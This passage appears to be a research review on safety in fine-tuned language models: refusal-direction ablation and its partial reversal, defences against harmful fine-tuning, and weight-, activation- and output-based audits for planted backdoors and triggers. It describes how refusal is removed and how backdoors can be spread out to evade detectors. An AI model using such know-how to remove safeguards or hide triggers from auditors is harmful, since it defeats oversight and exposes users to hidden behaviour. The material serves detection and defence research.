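A weight edit can remain in the weights after further training but lose its effect on the model's behaviour. Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026), in *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, showed this in five models with edits meant to remove refusal. For a unit refusal direction d, the full edit replaces each matrix W that writes to the residual stream with W − ddᵀW. This edit lowered the average refusal rate on harmful requests from 90% to 6%, but supervised fine-tuning on a general instruction dataset then raised it to 61%.

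Refusals made up only about 0.1% of that dataset, but this was apparently enough to bring the behaviour back. Unedited models had a refusal rate of 94% after the same training, so a few refusals in a training set may also help to preserve a safeguard. The edited models' refusal rate stayed at 7% after reinforcement learning. That run also used different data and settings, so the comparison does not show that reinforcement learning itself changes refusal less.

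Fine-tuning never reversed more than 0.79% of the edit. Glass and colleagues infer that the models recovered refusal through other pathways. That is plausible, but their measurements of the weights do not rule out a return of the original direction. The amount a matrix W writes along d is (dᵀW)x, which depends on both the length of dᵀW and its alignment with the input x. If dᵀW originally had length 10 and a cosine of 0.01 with an input of length 1, it contributed 0.1. A new dᵀW with only 1% of that length contributes the same amount if it points exactly along the input. Measuring the activations along d on harmful prompts would distinguish the two explanations.

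Glass and colleagues did not reapply the steering after training, so they did not test whether the old refusal direction still controlled the behaviour. Adding and ablating the original direction in the further-trained model would be a better test than comparing the old and new directions by cosine similarity, which would not settle the question because different vectors can have the same effect. An auditor who relies on a stored refusal direction would need to repeat the addition and ablation after every round of training.

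Safety can also weaken during a developer's own alignment process. In *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026), Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues found that preference training on Dolci, a common open dataset, made a model less resistant to jailbreaks than it had been after supervised training. To address this, they change what the model learns instead of protecting a region of it. One version of their method subtracts a score for an unwanted trait from the reward. In a test on Llama 3.1 8B, they planted traits such as overconfidence by altering 5% of the training examples, and this correction substantially reduced these traits. The developer must know which trait to look for.

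### Which kinds of training the defences withstand

Later training can be benign (harmless data), accidentally harmful (some bad examples in a useful dataset) or hostile (a trainer who wants to remove the safeguard). The table gives the evidence for each defence.

| Defence | Benign | Accidentally harmful | Hostile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freezing safety weights | Fails by 50 examples | No evidence | The trainer can unfreeze them |
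| LoX | Usually helps, but not at the highest learning rate on mathematics | No direct evidence | Reduces damage from fixed attacks on a well-aligned model |
| GuardSpace | 2.8% harmful answers, against 8.8% with LoRA | Holds with up to 20% unsafe data (2.4%, against 60.0%) | The trainer can leave it out |
| SC-LoRA | Holds on summaries, in one run | Holds with 1% harmful data, in one run | The trainer can leave it out |
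| Low-rank refusal training | Holds through further safety training only | No evidence | No evidence |

GuardSpace and SC-LoRA suit a company that fine-tunes models on its customers' data, because the company controls the training method even if a customer supplies harmful examples. They offer no protection once someone else has the weights. LoX builds its protection into the weights, so it can still apply when someone else fine-tunes them, but its tests used fixed datasets and training settings and did not include an attacker who keeps adjusting the attack until it works.

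LoX may also do little against ablation, which works regardless of the size of the component it removes. LoX extends a safeguard along its strongest directions, so the safeguard stays concentrated in just as few directions. Varied refusal openings are meant to spread it over more directions, but whether they help when several directions are removed is still untested.

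## Auditing released models through their weights and activations

People who download a fine-tuned model cannot assume that its trainer used any of these defences. They can inspect the model, but they often have only its weights, not its training data. Backdoors are especially hard to find because ordinary text does not contain the trigger. *When Explanations Betray Backdoors* (2026) notes that a compromised model can appear to work perfectly if the trigger never comes up in testing. Guessing the trigger is also impractical, since a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens allows about 5.8 × 10¹⁸ four-token phrases.

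Early work looked for backdoors in the activations. Anthropic's *Sleeper Agents* (2024) introduced the 2023/2024 backdoor described earlier. Later that year, Anthropic built a highly accurate probe for it from a single pair of texts without the trigger. But the best of 1,000 random directions also reached an AUROC of 95.3%. The backdoor was evidently so prominent in the activations that many directions could work as probes, and the researchers cautioned that this prominence might be an artefact of how they had inserted it.

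*Watch the Weights* (Zhong and Raghunathan, 2025) describes a harder case, a Llama 2 model that other researchers had poisoned during reinforcement learning so that it complied with harmful requests when a trigger was present. Probes built from contrasting sentences separated harmful requests from harmless ones, but did not cleanly separate triggered prompts from the rest. The main directions of variation in the activations revealed the trigger when the sample included 313 triggered prompts but not when it included 10, and an auditor who doesn't know the trigger has no triggered prompts to include.

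### How WeightWatch works

The weight update shows the effect of training even if the auditor's text does not contain the trigger. But an update has millions of entries, so an auditor can use it only if the important part lies in a few directions. Zhong and Raghunathan give a simple reason why it might. If training repeatedly adjusts a matrix on one example, and the input x to that matrix stays the same, every gradient has the form gxᵀ and their sum has rank 1. Training on many examples that contain the same trigger is somewhat close to this case.

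Their method, WeightWatch, starts by subtracting the base model's weights and decomposing the update into its singular vectors:

ΔW = Σ σ_i u_i v_iᵀ.

For an input a, the fine-tuned matrix therefore adds Σ σ_i (v_i·a) u_i to the original matrix's output. If σ₁ is 2 and a trigger raises v₁·a from 0.1 to 5, the addition along u₁ rises from 0.2 to 10. Zhong and Raghunathan apply this to the two matrices in each layer that write to the residual stream, the last matrix of attention and the last matrix of the MLP. They keep the top 20 output directions of each, or 40 per layer and 1,280 in a 32-layer model.

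WeightWatch then runs ordinary conversations through the fine-tuned model and records, for each direction, the lowest and highest cosine similarity with any token's activation. It flags a later input if any token's similarity falls outside any of these ranges by more than 0.01. If the normal range for a direction is −0.08 to 0.11, for example, a token at 0.35 is flagged. The method needs no examples of the backdoor. Because it computes new directions for every model, it relies on compactness but not on convergence, and would work even if no two backdoors shared a direction. A backdoor that adds the same vector to every prompt, like the one in Gemma 3 12B, might not stand out along that vector.

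With 1,280 ranges, false alarms could be a serious problem. Suppose the auditor has recorded n − 1 ordinary inputs and a new one arrives from the same source. Each of the n inputs is equally likely to have the highest value along a given direction, so the new one exceeds the old maximum with probability 1/n. It falls below the old minimum with the same probability. For t directions, the chance of at least one false alarm is therefore at most

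2t/n.

With 1,280 directions and 50,000 inputs, the bound is 2,560/50,000, or 5.1%. The implementation skips the last three layers, which lowers the bound, but keeps separate ranges for the user's and the model's tokens, which raises it. Measured false-alarm rates for the backdoored models were mostly below 1%. One reason is that the bound adds up the false alarms from every range, even though one unusual prompt can fall outside several ranges at once. The bound also holds only if new inputs resemble those used for calibration. If a coding company used a model whose ranges were calibrated on casual chat, false alarms could be far more common.

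### Detection rates

The table shows what percentage of conversations with a trigger or about an unlearned topic WeightWatch flagged, and what percentage of ordinary conversations it flagged by mistake. Some rows average several models or training checkpoints.

| Fine-tuning | Flagged | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Backdoor by LoRA, four models | 100 | 0.20–0.42 |
| Backdoor by LoRA, fifth model | 66.67 | 0.24 |
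| Backdoor by full fine-tuning, one word or two together | 100 | 0.56–0.59 |
| Backdoor by full fine-tuning, either of two words | 93.33 | 0.60 |
| Backdoor by reinforcement learning | 99.81 | 0.70 |
| Unlearning of Harry Potter | 91.00 | 1.79 |
| Unlearning of hazardous biology and cybersecurity by RMU | 36.21 | 0.74 |
| Unlearning of harmful content by redirected activations | 95.42 | 0.90 |

Zhong and Raghunathan attribute the 66.67% result to the model's trigger words, which included "2024" and "OpenAI". Both are common in ordinary conversations, so the normal ranges may already have included the backdoor's effects. When they trained a similar model with rarer trigger words, more of the alarms came before the model started to answer (52.53%, up from 27.27%). But WeightWatch still flagged only 69.70% of triggered conversations, so the common words explain at most part of the problem.

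Detection also depends on the training data. In an earlier version of the full fine-tuning experiment, the data were of lower quality and the models often wrote incoherently. WeightWatch flagged 99%, 56% and 73% of those models' triggered conversations for the three types of trigger, compared with 100%, 100% and 93% for the retrained models. Half of the examples in the new training set contained a trigger, a much larger share than a real attacker would need.

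For the models poisoned by reinforcement learning, monitoring separate directions caught more triggered prompts than measuring the overall change in activations. Flagging prompts whose activations differed most from the base model's caught between 12% and 97% of triggered prompts, depending on the model. The same training had also taught these models to refuse harmful requests, which changed their activations too. WeightWatch caught at least 98.7% of triggered prompts in each model because it could detect the backdoor along one direction even when refusal training had caused large changes along another.

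For unlearned models, a flag means that the conversation has reached a topic the model was supposed to forget. Ablating the flagged directions in the RMU model restored 77% of the lost accuracy on hazardous biology questions. Like the relearning tests, this indicates that unlearning suppressed the knowledge rather than removing it.

### What the directions revealed in OLMo, Qwen and Llama

Monitoring raises an alarm only when someone uses the trigger. To learn what fine-tuning had changed without waiting for an alarm, Zhong and Raghunathan ran a million conversations through three widely used instruction-tuned models. For each direction, they collected the conversations with the highest and lowest similarity to it and had GPT-5.1 summarise ten from each end in at most ten words. The table gives the percentage of directions whose summaries contained certain words, including "Midjourney", the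 name of an image generator.

| Word in the summary | OLMo 7B | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 1.6 | 5.4 | 5.5 |
| Math or formula | 1.5 | 2.1 | 5.3 |
| Step | 0.3 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| Emoji | 0.1 | 2.3 | 0.2 |
| Midjourney | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Politics or political | 0.0 | 0.5 | 0.0 |

Some of these differences matched the models' behaviour. On 50 prompts where emojis would be appropriate, Qwen used them in 50% of its answers, OLMo in 26% and Llama in 6%, although the summaries mentioned emojis about equally rarely for OLMo and Llama. On competition mathematics problems, Qwen and Llama used the word "first" in at least 70% of their answers and OLMo in 30%, which fits the counts for "step".

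OLMo's training data are public, so Zhong and Raghunathan could check what the method had missed. Three directions reflected requests for Midjourney prompts, which made up only about 0.1% of the examples, but none reflected political content, which made up 3.7% of the supervised examples. Zhong and Raghunathan suggest that training on a subject need not change a model's behaviour. This is plausible, but it means an auditor cannot infer from a missing direction that the subject was absent from training. Many summaries were also vague or described only where a conversation had been cut off. Repeating the analysis with random directions would show how many of the findings depend on the weight update.

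This search can find only behaviours that occur in the sample conversations, so it will miss a triggered behaviour if none of them contains the trigger. Including a few triggered conversations would help the search, since they should appear among the extremes. But it would also widen the normal ranges, which would make monitoring worse.

### Traces on unrelated text

Auditors can identify some fine-tunes without using any text on the subject of the training. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder and colleagues ran the first five tokens of each of 10,000 web texts through a model before and after fine-tuning and averaged the difference in activations at the middle layer. To interpret this difference, they translated it into tokens, for example by inserting it into a prompt that makes the model repeat a word. For a model trained on risky financial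 advice, the top tokens included "stocks", "investments" and "high". They also added the difference to the fine-tuned model's activations and collected the text the model then wrote.

Minder and colleagues gave these results to an auditing agent based on GPT-5, which had to work out what each of 33 models had learned. Some had learned false facts, and others had learned to give bad advice, express a love of cats or hint at a secret word. The agent could also send a limited number of prompts to the original and fine-tuned models. Another model graded the agent's descriptions from 1 to 5, where a 2 generally required only the broad subject. The table shows the percentage of models for which the agent's average grade reached each level.

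| Agent's information | Prompts allowed | Grade of at least 2 | Grade of at least 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation differences | 0 | 82 | 24 |
| Activation differences | 5 | 91 | 30 |
| Ordinary answers only | 50 | 39 | 1 |

The activation differences clearly helped the agent more than 50 extra prompts did. The agent also did not need the exact starting model. In a test on false facts, it did about as well when it compared a fine-tuned chat model with the base model from before chat training.

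Minder and colleagues think these traces come from overfitting to the theme that all the training examples share. To test this, they computed the average shift in activations between the original and fine-tuned models, then replaced the fine-tuned model's component along that direction with the original model's. This raised loss on the fine-tuning data, so the shift had been useful there. In a Qwen and a Llama model, it also lowered loss on ordinary web text, where the shift had been harmful.

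The traces became much weaker when Minder and colleagues added just 4,000 web documents to 40,000 documents of false facts. With 40,000 web documents, the agent's average grade was no longer above 2 in any setting. However, some models, particularly Llama, also learned the false facts less well. Training on broad chat data left almost no readable trace.

Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, separated the effect of dilution from that of weaker learning by adjusting the training until related models showed the planted behaviour about equally often. They trained 61 small models with habits such as favouring Italian food, then tried to identify the habits with several methods, including an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. Adding an equal amount of unrelated data substantially lowered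 the oracle's accuracy in two of eight comparisons, raised it in two and made little difference in four. Part of the earlier drop may therefore have come from weaker learning, although the two studies used different models, habits and data.

How the model learned the habit mattered more. Building it into the developer's normal preference training often made it harder to identify than adding it afterwards. It was hardest to identify in students trained on the answers of a model that already had the habit, where the oracle succeeded 16.3% of the time, compared with 41.1% in directly trained models. Szablewski and colleagues suggest that the usual training examples have an unnatural style that makes the habit conspicuous, whereas a student learns from ordinary-looking answers. These methods may therefore work less well on a real release than on the usual test models.

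### Comparing audits on the same backdoors

Output probabilities can also show what a fine-tune changed. *Diff Mining* (2026) looks for tokens that the fine-tuned model makes more likely on generic text. It found more relevant tokens than the activation method of Minder and colleagues at every tested mixture of pretraining and fine-tuning data, up to a ratio of two to one.

*Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) compared weights, activations and outputs on five backdoors in Qwen3.5-4B. One backdoor made the model mention whales when a prompt contained a trigger. The auditor's methods had no access to such prompts, and were scored by the highest rank they gave any whale-related word among 72,558 candidates.

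The simplest decoder for turning a direction x into words scores each token by the dot product of x with that token's output vector. This assumes that later layers leave x unchanged. A better decoder first multiplies x by a matrix J, an estimate from ordinary text of how a small change at x's layer alters the final layer. Petrowitsch and colleagues used a refined version of J that filters out noisy estimates. They also tested variants of the backdoor designed to evade particular kinds of audit.

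| What the method compares | Ordinary backdoor | Hidden from activations and outputs | Hidden from weights, two variants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights, refined decoder | 1 | 1 | 101 and 261 |
| Activations, simple decoder | 131 | 13,983 | 131 and 4 |
| Activations, refined decoder | 2 | 368 | 2 and 1 |
| Output probabilities | 1 | 8,582 | 1 and 1 |

Every method failed on at least one variant, so an auditor should compare weights as well as activations or outputs. The weight method with the refined decoder put a relevant word in its top ten in 11 of 12 cases, which covered all the backdoors and their variants hidden from activations and outputs. But Petrowitsch and colleagues chose the relevant words in advance, whereas a real auditor would have to recognise an unexpected word such as "whale" as suspicious.

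They also trained controls on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers. One backdoor, trained with LoRA, made the model comply with harmful requests. The weight method ranked refusal words first for this backdoor, but it ranked them just as highly in the control, so it had detected that fine-tuning changed refusal but not that a trigger could switch refusal off.

### Reading the trigger

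The methods so far look for the behaviour. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, looks for the trigger by measuring how strongly the update responds to each token k:

s(k) = ‖ΔW x_k‖,

where x_k is the token's typical activation in the base model, averaged over a few neutral contexts. The suspect model never has to run. The raw scores are of little use, because two unrelated clean fine-tunes of the same base model give scores with a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore compares each token's score with its mean and standard deviation across clean fine-tunes. If a common word scores 10 against a clean mean of 9.5 and a standard deviation of 1, it is only 0.5 standard deviations above normal. A trigger word that scores 4 against a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.2 is 10 above.

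In two small models, the top candidate was part of the real trigger phrase for all 14 ordinary backdoors. The training data also contained decoy phrases that resembled the trigger but came with honest answers, so the method was not just finding phrases that recurred in training. The score can identify a trigger without locating the mechanism behind the backdoor. When Khilar restored all the scanned weights to their original values, the backdoor still worked 97% of the time.

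Some audits only classify a model as clean or poisoned. Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, summarised each LoRA update in 20 numbers based on its singular values and trained a simple classifier on labelled examples. It correctly classified every new update in tests on three models with 2 to 3 billion parameters. Detection may be harder in larger models. Khilar cites a study in which the AUROC of detection from weights fell from 1.00 at 1.5 billion parameters to 0.65 at 7 billion.

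### When there is less to find

Most of these methods need a base model to compare with. Zhong and Raghunathan applied WeightWatch to the fine-tuned weights alone, on five models where the full method had worked almost perfectly. At a false alarm rate of about 10%, it caught every triggered conversation in two models, but only 45%, 43% and 7% in the others. Szablewski and colleagues also got their best results with a reference model, which outsiders auditing a proprietary model may not have.

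A small backdoor inside a large, legitimate fine-tune could also go undetected. In the tests by Petrowitsch and colleagues, at least 20% of the training examples were used to train the backdoor. If ordinary training produced 30 directions stronger than the backdoor's, a method that keeps only the 20 strongest would miss it. Altaf's measurements showed that full fine-tuning updates have a long tail of weaker directions, which makes this more likely.

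An attacker who knows the audit can make the update less conspicuous, for example by spreading it out. Zhong and Raghunathan acknowledge that WeightWatch cannot withstand such an attacker. Khilar tested an attacker who knew the scoring method when training the backdoor. The method failed to identify the trigger in either of two designs, although both backdoors still worked every time. Khilar also cites proofs that, for some kinds of network, someone who constructs the weights directly can plant a backdoor that no efficient audit can detect. The proofs do not cover backdoors installed by training on poisoned examples, which may always leave traces that an auditor could find.
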